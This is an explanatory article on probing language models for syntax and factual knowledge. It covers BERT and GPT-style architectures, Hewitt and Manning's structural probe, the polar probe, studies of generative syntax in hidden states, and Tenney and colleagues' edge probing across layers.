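# What probing shows about syntax, linguistic structure and factual recall in language models

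## How language models process text and what a probe measures

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of ordinary text. The text has no labels for nouns, subjects or clauses, and no table of which monument is in which city. Trained models still produce mostly grammatical sentences and many true statements, so researchers ask whether anything inside a model corresponds to a parse tree, or to the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and if so, in which part. In probing, a researcher records the model's internal vectors for a set of sentences and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from those vectors alone. Other methods delete or swap information in the vectors, or change the model's weights, which are the numbers that the model learns in training and that are the same for every input.

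### From a sentence to hidden states

Nearly all the models discussed here are Transformers, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The basic design hardly changed between 2018 and 2023, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains it in technical detail.

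Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Google model of that name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Its tokeniser keeps common words whole but splits *flightless* into *flight* and *less*. It cuts the sentence *Anna fed the dog before she left.* into eight tokens, counting the full stop but not the special markers that BERT adds to every input.

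The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The list has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, and 1,024 in BERT-large. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position, since word order would otherwise be lost. At this stage, *left* has the same token vector as it would in *her left hand*.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. For each token *i* the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, all from the token's current vector. To update *she*, it multiplies the query for *she* with the key of every token in the sentence and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

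$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer then uses these weights to average the value vectors and adds the result to the vector for *she*. If the weight on *Anna* is large, the vector for *she* now includes information from the vector for *Anna*. Each layer of BERT-base runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights.

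The second part of the layer is the MLP sublayer, also called the feed-forward layer. It transforms each token's vector separately, so no information moves between tokens. In BERT-base, it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 768 and adds it to the input vector.

A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer. BERT-base produces 13 vectors for each of the eight tokens in the sentence about Anna (the starting vector and one after every layer), which makes 104 vectors and about 80,000 numbers. Probing uses these vectors as its data. By the upper layers, the vector for *left* in this sentence differs from the one in *her left hand*, because attention has mixed in the neighbouring words. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) contrasts such vectors with older word embeddings, which gave each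 word the same vector wherever it occurred. After the last layer, an output step converts a hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### BERT and GPT-style models

Models with this design differ in what they learn to predict. BERT learns to fill in missing words. During training, a random 15% of the tokens become prediction targets. If *hairy* is chosen in Devlin and colleagues' example, *my dog is hairy*, a mask marker replaces it 80% of the time, a random word replaces it 10% of the time (*my dog is apple*), and it stays unchanged 10% of the time. The model has to recover the original word. Because the input doesn't reliably show which words the model will have to predict, it needs a useful vector at every position. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage really followed another.

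Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the prediction for a masked word draws on everything before and after it. Masking makes this possible because, without it, information about a word would leak through its neighbours back to the position where the model predicts that word, making the task trivial.

GPT-style models predict the next token, and each position can attend only to itself and to positions on its left. Their design is otherwise close to BERT's, and Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as the first GPT so that they could compare the two models. Researchers also call BERT-style models masked or bidirectional, and GPT-style models autoregressive or unidirectional.

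A GPT-style model reads left to right, so its vectors for *Anna* are the same whatever comes next and cannot hold the information that Anna is the subject of *fed*. That information can appear only at *fed* or later. In BERT it can appear at either word, so comparing the two models at the same position may understate what GPT encodes. The left-to-right design is convenient for studying facts, however. Given the prompt *The Eiffel Tower is located in*, the model's next-word probabilities are its answer, and the hidden state at *Tower* does not depend on anything after the name.

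Much of the evidence on grammar concerns BERT, although it is now an old and small model. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, with a cut-off in July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results collected in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%.

### Grammatical categories and the classical pipeline

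The properties that probes look for mostly come from linguistics and from older language software. The sentence about Anna contains an example of each.

| Category | What it describes | In *Anna fed the dog before she left* |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of a word | *fed* is a verb, *dog* a noun |
| Constituent | A group of words that forms a unit | *the dog* is a noun phrase |
| Dependency | A link from a word to the word it depends on | *dog* depends on *fed*, as its object |
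| Named entity | A name and its type | *Anna* is a person |
| Semantic role | The part someone or something plays in an event | Anna does the feeding, the dog receives the food |
| Coreference | Expressions that refer to the same thing | *she* refers to Anna |

The dependencies of a sentence form a dependency tree, in which every word except one, the root, depends on exactly one other word. In *Anna fed the dog before she left*, the root is *fed*. *Anna*, *dog* and *left* depend on *fed*, *the* depends on *dog*, and *before* and *she* depend on *left*, so six links connect the seven words. A constituent parse describes the same sentence with nested brackets. *The dog* is nested inside *fed the dog before she left*, which is nested inside the whole sentence.

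Semantic roles resemble grammatical relations but don't always match them. In *The dog was fed by Anna*, the dog is the subject, but Anna does the feeding. Coreference can depend on information outside grammar, since *she* could refer to Anna or to another woman, depending on the story.

Before neural networks took over, engineers computed these categories with separate programs that ran one after another. The example settings for the Stanford CoreNLP toolkit list these steps: cut the text into tokens, split it into sentences, tag parts of speech, reduce words to their dictionary forms, find named entities, parse, and resolve coreference. Each program adds its labels to a shared record of the text, where later programs can read them. The order matters because a parser does better with part-of-speech tags, and a coreference program needs the noun phrases to be identified first.

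The same order is also a weakness, because later steps don't correct an early mistake. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) discusses a sentence that begins *he smoked Toronto in the playoffs*. The clue that Toronto is a sports team here is that somebody "smoked", or beat, it. A pipeline that assigns entity types before semantic roles has to label Toronto as a city or a team before that clue is available.

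Tenney and colleagues claim that BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline, which they list as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The CoreNLP example puts named entities before parsing and has no step for semantic roles. The pipeline is thus partly a convention. Tagging comes first and coreference last, but engineers had some freedom in choosing and ordering the steps between them.

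### Factual associations

A factual association consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Eiffel Tower*, *located in*, *Paris*. Someone who knows English can parse the sentence about Anna from its words alone, but knowing English is not enough to complete *The Eiffel Tower is located in* with *Paris*. A model that completes the prompt correctly must have learned the link between tower and city during training and stored it in its weights. The weights must also store knowledge of English grammar, but that knowledge applies to any sentence, whereas the Paris fact concerns one subject. The question of storage therefore comes up mainly in work on facts, where it makes sense to ask whether some small set of weights stores one fact but not similar ones.

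### The probing recipe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sixth layer of BERT-base carries information about parts of speech. She starts with sentences in which people or a reliable tagger have labeled each word's part of speech. She runs them through BERT and saves the hidden states after layer 6, each paired with the correct tag for its word. She keeps BERT's weights frozen throughout. This is essential, as Tenney and colleagues point out, because further training could change the hidden states to suit the new task, and the probe would then measure the effect of that training.

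Next she trains the probe. The simplest common choice is a linear classifier, which multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*, adds a vector *b*, and picks the tag with the highest value in *Wh + b*. With 17 possible tags and 768 numbers per hidden state, *W* has 13,056 entries, compared with 110 million parameters in BERT-base. Finally she runs the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on and counts the correct tags.

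A probe receives one hidden state when it tests for a property of a single word, and the vectors inside both stretches of text when it tests for a relation between two stretches. *What do you learn from context?* uses the second design. If such a probe can identify *Anna* as the one doing the feeding without access to the rest of the sentence, then the vectors for *Anna* and *fed* must already contain the information required to do so.

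*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probing formally. A language model *f* turns a text *x* into hidden states $f_l(x)$ at layer *l*, and a probe *g* maps these to a predicted label. The probe's score therefore depends on *g* and its labelled data as well as on *f* and the text *f* was trained on. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. To judge whether that is high, researchers can compare it with the score from always guessing the most frequent label, from a probe on simple fixed word vectors, or from a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Human accuracy or the score of the best dedicated system gives a ceiling. Researchers also use control tasks, with arbitrary labels, to check how much a probe can learn by itself.

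Probes are also limited to categories that somebody has already defined and annotated, which in practice often means English data and familiar grammatical labels. Researchers need to choose test data carefully too, because a probe can score well for the wrong reason. For instance, long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, so a probe for tree depth could do well using only information about sentence length.

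In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem by sampling sentences so that length and depth were no longer correlated. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5. In their verb tense task, no target verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising that *fed* is past tense. Each task had 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences.

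### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, applied the approach to the hidden states of a neural translation system. Earlier translation software could have syntax built in, but the neural system learned only from strings of words, so Shi and colleagues asked what kind of syntactic information it learned, and how much.

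Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied systems that compress a whole sentence into one vector. They built three tests from 200,000 Wikipedia sentences: how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Conneau and colleagues expanded this to ten tasks, including sentence length, tree depth and whether the subject was singular or plural, and called them "probing tasks". According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the work flourished between 2016 and 2019. BERT gave researchers a new model to probe, with a separate vector for every token at every layer.

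### Four claims about information in a model

It is easy to conclude too much from a good probe score. After *the dog near the trees*, for example, a model should assign a higher probability to *barks* than to *bark*. If a probe can identify the noun as singular from the hidden state for *dog*, researchers might conclude that this information is decodable, localised, used by the model, or stored in particular weights. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a later claim can be true without an earlier one. A model could use information that is spread over all its layers, or information in a form that no probe can yet decode.

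*Decodable* means only that a probe can recover the information from hidden states. The evidence is a score on held-out text that beats sensible baselines and that the probe could not have reached by memorising. A probe's failure is harder to interpret. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way. Tenney and colleagues are rightly more cautious and allow that the information may be present in a form that the particular probe cannot detect.

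Information is *localised* if it is concentrated in particular layers, positions or components, so showing this requires evidence that it is weak or absent elsewhere. A high probe score at layer 6 is little evidence of localisation if layers 2 and 10 score just as well. Even a full comparison across layers needs careful interpretation, because each layer adds to the vectors it receives. What layer 4 contributes may still be readable at layer 10, after the relevant computation has finished. Probe scores can show where information becomes readable, but to find where the model computes it, researchers have to disturb one component at a time and compare the effects.

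The claim that the model *uses* the information is causal. A probe is a separate classifier trained afterwards, and the language model may not use the information the probe detects. Testing the claim requires an intervention, a deliberate change to hidden states or weights. For example, a researcher could alter the hidden state for *dog* so that it resembles a plural and see whether the model's prediction shifts from *barks* to *bark*. The output must change in the specific way the claim predicts, and a random alteration of the same size should not produce that change. Otherwise the experiment may only show that damaged models perform worse. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19% of the studies they reviewed.

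A claim that a model *stores* a fact is about its weights, because they persist between texts, whereas a hidden state exists only while the model processes a particular text. To show that certain weights store the location of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher might change them so that the model answers *Rome*. The model should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and it should still place the Louvre in Paris. Even then, the original fact may be stored elsewhere, and the edit may only override it later in the computation. The researcher therefore also needs to show that equally large edits to other weights don't change the answer, or do so much less effectively.

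## Probes that recover parse trees from hidden states

A part-of-speech probe takes one hidden state and returns one label. A parse tree is harder to test for because it covers the whole sentence, and a probe that labels word pairs one at a time could score well even if the hidden states contained nothing like a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore introduced the structural probe, which tests whether the distance between two words' hidden states, measured in the right way, matches the distance between the words in the dependency tree.

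### Tree distance as vector distance

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In *Anna fed the dog before she left*, *Anna* and *dog* are two links apart because both depend on *fed*. *Dog* and *before* are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree (*dog*, *fed*, *left*, *before*). The full set of distances determines the tree, except for the direction of its links, because joining every pair of words at distance 1 rebuilds it.

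Hidden states also carry information about meaning, position and much else, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between them to match a tree. The probe therefore multiplies them by a matrix *B* first:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The probe subtracts one word's hidden state from the other's, multiplies the difference by *B*, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. *B* contains all the probe's parameters and stays the same for every pair of words in every sentence. For BERT-base, a square *B* has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. When BERT's tokeniser splits a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning average the pieces' vectors.

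A small example shows why the probe squares the distance. If three words form a chain, a–b–c, and *B* places them at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the squared distance is 1 from a to b, 1 from b to c, and 1² + 1² = 2 from a to c. These distances match the number of links between each pair of words. The ordinary distance from a to c would be √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2.

Ordinary distance could still represent this chain if the three words lay on a straight line, but it fails once the tree branches. *Fed* has three dependents, each one link from *fed* and two links from the other dependents. Two points at distance 1 from *fed* can be at distance 2 from each other only if they are directly opposite each other, which leaves no place for a third. With squared distance, each link can have length 1 and be at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any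 two words then equals the number of links between them.

Hewitt and Manning chose the squared version because it consistently worked better, and left explaining why to future work. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, credit Coenen and colleagues with a later theoretical motivation based on placing trees in Euclidean space.

### Training the probe and reading off the parse

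Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper sentences with parses. Training looks for the matrix that makes predicted distances as close as possible to tree distances:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the sentences, $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$, and $d_{T_\ell}$ is the distance between two words in its parse tree. A sentence of 40 words has 16 times as many word pairs as a sentence of 10, so dividing by the squared length stops long sentences from dominating.

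On a new sentence, the predicted distances won't be exact whole numbers, so Hewitt and Manning get a parse by computing a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find this tree is to start from any word and repeatedly add the shortest link between a word already in the tree and one outside it. If the predicted distances are 0.9 for a–b, 1.2 for b–c and 1.8 for a–c, the procedure keeps a–b and b–c.

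The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of correct tree links that the spanning tree contains. It ignores the direction of links, their grammatical labels, and punctuation. Linking each word to the next would score 50% on the sentence about Anna, because three of the six links are right (*Anna*–*fed*, *the*–*dog* and *she*–*left*). Hewitt and Manning also report a rank correlation, which measures how well the predicted distances order all the word pairs, linked or not, from nearest to farthest.

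A companion probe predicts depth, the number of links between a word and the root. It has its own matrix $B$ and predicts each word's depth from that word's hidden state alone, as $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$. In the example sentence, *fed* has depth 0, *Anna*, *dog* and *left* have depth 1, and *the*, *before* and *she* have depth 2. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent, so depth gives the direction of each link, which distance does not.

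### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo. ELMo is slightly older and reads text with recurrent layers instead of attention. Their baselines contain information useful to a parser but could not produce a parse on their own. The scores are percentages.

| Input to the probe | UUAS | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Word order only (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
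| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, with nearby words weighted more | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline. Its weights are random, so it contains no learned grammar, yet a probe on it recovers nearly 60% of the links. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly simple departures from word order. BERT-large beats this baseline by 22.7 points and plain word order by 33.6, and the obvious explanation is the language model's training. However, the untrained layer copies ELMo's design, so it is a better baseline for ELMo than for BERT. The exact equivalent for BERT would have been a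 BERT with random weights.

Scores differed clearly between layers, and the BERT layers in the table lie a little past the middle of each network. In BERT-large, layer 15 has a higher UUAS than layer 16, but layer 16 is slightly better at finding the root and at ranking distances (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.86).

Hewitt and Manning also trained narrower probes, in which *B* reduces each hidden state to *k* numbers. For ELMo and both sizes of BERT, UUAS stopped improving once *k* reached 64 or 128. They were surprised that so few dimensions were enough, and found it curious that the number was similar across the three models. Sentence length may partly explain this. If every link needs its own perpendicular direction, an exact tree for a 50-word sentence takes 49 dimensions in any model.

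Hewitt and Manning concluded that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". Their probe tests a strict version of this claim, that one fixed way of measuring distance works for all pairs of words in all sentences. They noted that a deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly parse more accurately. The scores support the claim as an approximation. With 82.5% of links correct, a 20-word sentence would have about three wrong links on average, so the probe does not recover the entire tree for many longer sentences. The result also shows only what a probe can decode, as Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the same work, makes clear.

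### An ordinary parser of the same size

The structural probe is an unusual way to parse. Software engineers had long trained parsers to get the tree right, without asking for correct distances between words that are far apart in it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues wanted to know what the new design added, so they trained a conventional parser with exactly the same parameters, a single matrix *B* that defines distances between hidden states. Only the training objective differed:

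$$\sum_{(i,j) \in t} d_B(w_i, w_j) \; - \; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} d_B(w_i, w_j)$$

The left-hand sum is the total length of the links in the correct tree *t*, and the right-hand sum is the total length of the shortest tree under the current distances. If the shortest tree is the correct one, the difference is zero and there is nothing left to learn from that sentence.

This objective constrains distances much less, because the parser only needs to separate near pairs from far ones for the minimum spanning tree to recover the parse. For the chain a–b–c, distances of 1 for a–b, 1 for b–c and 50 for a–c give a perfect result, because the minimum spanning tree is still a–b–c. The structural probe's objective would penalise the 50 heavily, since the true distance is 2.

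Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages: Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher rank correlation of distances in all nine. When they recomputed both methods' distances from their predicted trees and correlated those with the correct distances, the average difference between the methods fell to 0.0006.

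Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that each tool did best on the measure closest to its training objective. The hidden states were the same throughout, so the 11.1-point difference in English reflects the extraction method, not the model. UUAS figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the probe, treebank and layer match. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS to the correlation because parsing researchers understand it better. Their parser strengthens the case that hidden states encode a tree, since it found more of the tree with no more parameters.

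One reviewer objected that the idea of a tree is built into the parser's training, so the parser cannot show that trees arise in the model unaided. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. Their reply seems right, and it applies to any probe that learns from annotated parses.

### Other languages, link types and directions

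Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on multilingual BERT. They reported that the probes recover tree distances in languages other than English, and that the model encodes syntax along approximately the same directions in vector space across languages.

The structural probe cannot tell a subject from an object, because a link has a length but no label. In 2024, Diego-Simón, d'Ascoli and colleagues added labels and directions with what they called the polar probe, which uses angles as well as distances. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, set out how it works. For each link *e*, take the difference between the two words' hidden states, multiply it by *B*, and set its sign according to which word is the head. Call the resulting arrow $p_e$. The probe keeps the structural probe's distance objective and adds a second one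 for angles:

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{e, e' \in \Omega} \left( \cos(p_e, p_{e'}) - \mathbb{1}[e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same type}] \right)^2$$

The set Ω contains links from many sentences, and the last term is 1 if two links have the same grammatical type and 0 otherwise. The cosine of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the arrows for all subject links towards one direction and those for all object links towards a perpendicular one. Reversing a link reverses its arrow, which is how the probe represents the link's direction.

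The polar probe cannot meet both objectives exactly in every sentence. *Anna*–*fed* and *she*–*left* are both subject links, so their arrows should ideally be identical. But then the arrow from *Anna* to *she* is the same as the one from *fed* to *left*, which puts *Anna* and *she* at a squared distance of 1, although they are three links apart in the tree. Training therefore has to balance the two objectives, and a weighting factor (10 in the 2025 study) sets how much the angles count.

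### Which sentences the probe gets wrong

A probe's average score on newspaper or web text can hide systematic errors. For example, many links in English join neighbouring words, and a probe can get those right by favouring nearby words. To look for such effects, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two GPT-style models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained the probes on the English Web Treebank, which contains parsed text from blogs and other websites, then tested them on held-out web sentences and 80,000 artificial ones.

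The artificial sentences vary how far apart a subject and its verb are, how deep they are in the tree, and whether other nouns interfere:

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | *The mouse quickly and silently moves* |
| Prepositional phrases | *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* |
| Nested relative clauses | *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* |
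| Clauses added on the right | *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* |

The distance between linked words in a sentence affected the probes' accuracy most. In the sentences with adverbs, where no other noun could be mistaken for the verb's subject, separating the subject and verb by three words cut accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, and at a depth of 10 on web text, the probes did no better than a baseline that used the raw hidden states without a trained matrix.

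Nested relative clauses separate the effects of depth and distance, because the innermost subject and verb are the deepest but also the closest together. Within such a sentence, the probe recovered the inner links more accurately than the outer ones, so proximity outweighed depth, the opposite of what one would hope for from a measure of tree structure.

Word predictability, by contrast, had little effect on accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that probes should be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones, although they also cite earlier evidence that probes generalise poorly to sentences made of invented words.

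The polar probe's most serious failure was on sentences as simple as *The keys to the cabinet are big*, where *cabinet* is an attractor, a noun near the verb that is not its subject. With a single prepositional phrase of this kind, the probe produced more wrong parses than right ones, often linking the verb to both nouns. It did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and worse again when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The probe made this error somewhat less often on BERT-large than on the GPT-style models, possibly because BERT-large's hidden states include information from both sides of a word.

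The informal account by the Stanford NLP Group had been more hopeful. It showed four sentences with increasing numbers of attractors, and the subject and verb stayed close together in the distances from BERT-large. It offered these sentences as an illustration and left a full study to others. It also noted that the trees contained errors no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb. The larger test shows that closeness between subject and verb is not enough to link them in the tree, because the spanning tree keeps the shortest links and a nearby attractor may be just as close.

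These errors could come from the probe or from the language model. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which would bias any probe towards short links. They add that the model may encode syntax in a curved shape that no single matrix can flatten, or may not fully represent the structure. Their experiments do not decide between these explanations. The probes still beat the raw hidden states and a word-order baseline by a wide margin overall. But the average score comes disproportionately from links that word order would also predict, and it is a poor guide to how well a model represents the constructions that make hierarchy necessary. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that, across 32 models, it also does not predict how well a model tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

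### Structure that dependency trees leave out

Dependency trees have one node per word, and they don't show some differences between sentences. *They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him* have the same tree. With *wanted*, the same people do the wanting and the annoying, whereas with *seemed* they only do the annoying. Generative syntax, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, describes the difference with larger trees that include silent elements. In these trees, the clause after *wanted* has one more layer at the top than the clause after *seemed*.

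Training a probe on such trees would be hard, because many of their nodes correspond to no word and linguists disagree about the details. In *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, Kennedy (2025) avoided the problem by training ordinary structural probes on dependency trees and applying them to pairs like the one above. The correct dependency distances are identical within each pair, so if the predicted distances differ systematically, the hidden states must contain something that the dependency tree does not.

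Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six verbs like *seem* and six like *want*, and tested eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. She excluded word pairs that the probe had misparsed, about 12% of the total. These are the average predicted distances:

| Word pair | Links in the dependency tree | With *wanted* | With *seemed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *They* and *annoy* | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
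| *They* and *to* | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| *They* and *him* | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| *annoy* and *him* (comparison pair) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The distances from the subject into the lower clause are longer with *wanted*, as expected from the larger tree, while the distance for the comparison pair does not change. The effect held in seven of the eight models for *annoy* and *him*, and was borderline in the medium-sized GPT-2. For *to*, it was significant in only two models, although an extra layer above the lower clause should increase the distance to every word in that clause. Kennedy suggests that *to* may behave differently because it has so little meaning of its own.

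*Want* and *seem* also differ in meaning, and this alone could shift the distances, because attention mixes information from the verb into the vectors around it. Kennedy considers this objection and replies that syntax and meaning are hard to separate in people too. That is a fair point about language, but it means her results show a difference between two classes of verb, and the extra layer is one possible explanation.

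Kennedy's *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations* applies the same idea to questions such as *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* In each, *what* is the object of the last verb, so the two words are one link apart in the dependency tree. In generative trees, the lower clause is smallest after *see* and largest after *think*. This evidence is weaker because the probe, trained on layer 16 of BERT-large, found the link between *what* and the last verb in only 4,034 of the 18,252 sentences, and Kennedy analysed only those.

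Kennedy's statistics are also less clear than her discussion suggests. She reports longer distances for larger clauses, but several of the coefficients are negative, and the effect appears only in combination with the number of intervening words. By her figures, the distance with five intervening words is about 0.12 longer after *think* than after *see*. The distance after *expect* is longer than after *see* only when there are more than about seven intervening words. Kennedy acknowledges that BERT may have learned only the difference between finite verbs, which carry tense, and non-finite ones.

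Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used the same three kinds of question but looked for a pattern that clause size alone would not predict. They measured the distance between the lower subject and its verb (*him* and *eat*, or *he* and *ate*) in 1,000 sets of three sentences, using 13 GPT-style models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The distance was longer in *expect him to eat* and shorter in *think he ate* than in *see him eat*. Both effects appeared in most layers of all 13 models but were modest, at roughly 5% to 20% of the baseline distance. When Chen and Chin kept the main verb the same and changed only the type of clause, the finite clause still had the shorter distance in every model, so the main verb's meaning cannot fully explain the difference.

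They explain the pattern with phases, which in recent generative theory are stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes and then closes off. They say words inside the same completed phase are more tightly connected. But in *think he ate*, a phase boundary separates *he* from *ate*, which should push them apart, while a larger phase encloses both, which should pull them together. The prediction of a shorter distance depends on the second influence being stronger, which the theory alone does not establish.

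Chen and Chin also intervened on the models by replacing the hidden state of the main verb with one from a different type of sentence, while leaving the words unchanged. They then measured the probe distances further on. Phase theory predicts that the distance between *what* and the lower subject and the distance between the lower subject and its verb will change in opposite directions. This happened in 8 of the 13 models. The test shows that information from the main verb affects the geometry of the lower clause, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' predictions depend on that geometry.

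There may also be a simpler explanation. Some grammarians attach *him* in *expect him to eat* to *expect*, as its object. Chen and Chin mention this analysis and note that it would increase the tree distance between *him* and *eat*. If *him* also attaches to *see* in *see him eat*, then *he ate* is the only pair with a direct link, and a dependency probe should predict a shorter distance for it. The extra length in *him to eat* could then come from the intervening *to*, given the bias towards nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues found. Swapping the main verb would not rule this out, because a different verb may also change what *him* attaches to. Chen and Chin found that the tree distance stayed constant in 98.8% of their sets, but they used an automatic parser to check. The probe learned its distances from the annotation in the English Web Treebank, so they should be checked against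 how that treebank annotates such sentences.

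## Comparing layers: does BERT follow the steps of a language-processing pipeline?

Hewitt and Manning found the most syntax-tree links at layer 15 of BERT-large's 24 layers. Other properties may be easiest to read at other depths, and Tenney and colleagues claim that these depths follow the order of the classical pipeline. Later researchers have asked whether that order reflects the kind of task, the length of text it involves, or the way the probe combines layers.

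### One test for eight tasks

A tagger, a parser and a coreference program produce different kinds of output, so their scores are hard to compare. *What do you learn from context?* introduced edge probing, which turns all these tasks into labelling. The researcher gives the probe the vectors for one or two spans (stretches of consecutive words), and the probe returns a label. In *Anna fed the dog before she left*, the span *the dog* should get the label "noun phrase". The pair *fed* and *the dog* should get the label for whoever receives the food, and the pair *Anna* and *she* should get a "yes" for coreference.

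The probe shrinks each vector to 256 numbers, takes a learned weighted average of the vectors within each span, and passes the result to a small neural network that picks the label. The probe receives no vectors from outside the spans.

The tasks are easier for the probes than for ordinary language-processing software because the probes are given the spans. A parser must work out which words depend on each other, whereas the dependency probe is given two linked words and only has to label the link. The probe's score therefore measures something different from UUAS, which counts the links a probe finds and ignores their labels.

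Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. Six label parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The seventh, semantic proto-roles, breaks roles down into properties, such as whether a participant acted on purpose or changed during the event. The eighth, relation classification, names the relation between two nouns. In a sentence about a mission that sends names into space, for example, the correct relation is an entity moving to a destination. The score for every task is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the probe finds).

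### Two ways to place a task in the network

The first method gives the probe a blend of all the layers and lets it learn how much of each to use:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token *i* after layer $\ell$, with layer 0 as the starting vector. The mixing weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to one, and γ scales the result. The probe learns all these numbers together with its other parameters, separately for each task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

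$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 0 to 3, it is 2.0. Like any average, it can hide the shape of the distribution. In BERT-large, equal weights on all layers give a centre of gravity of 12, and so does a weight of 1 on layer 12 alone. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights depart from equality, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

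$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \log\left( (L+1)\, s^{(\ell)} \right)$$

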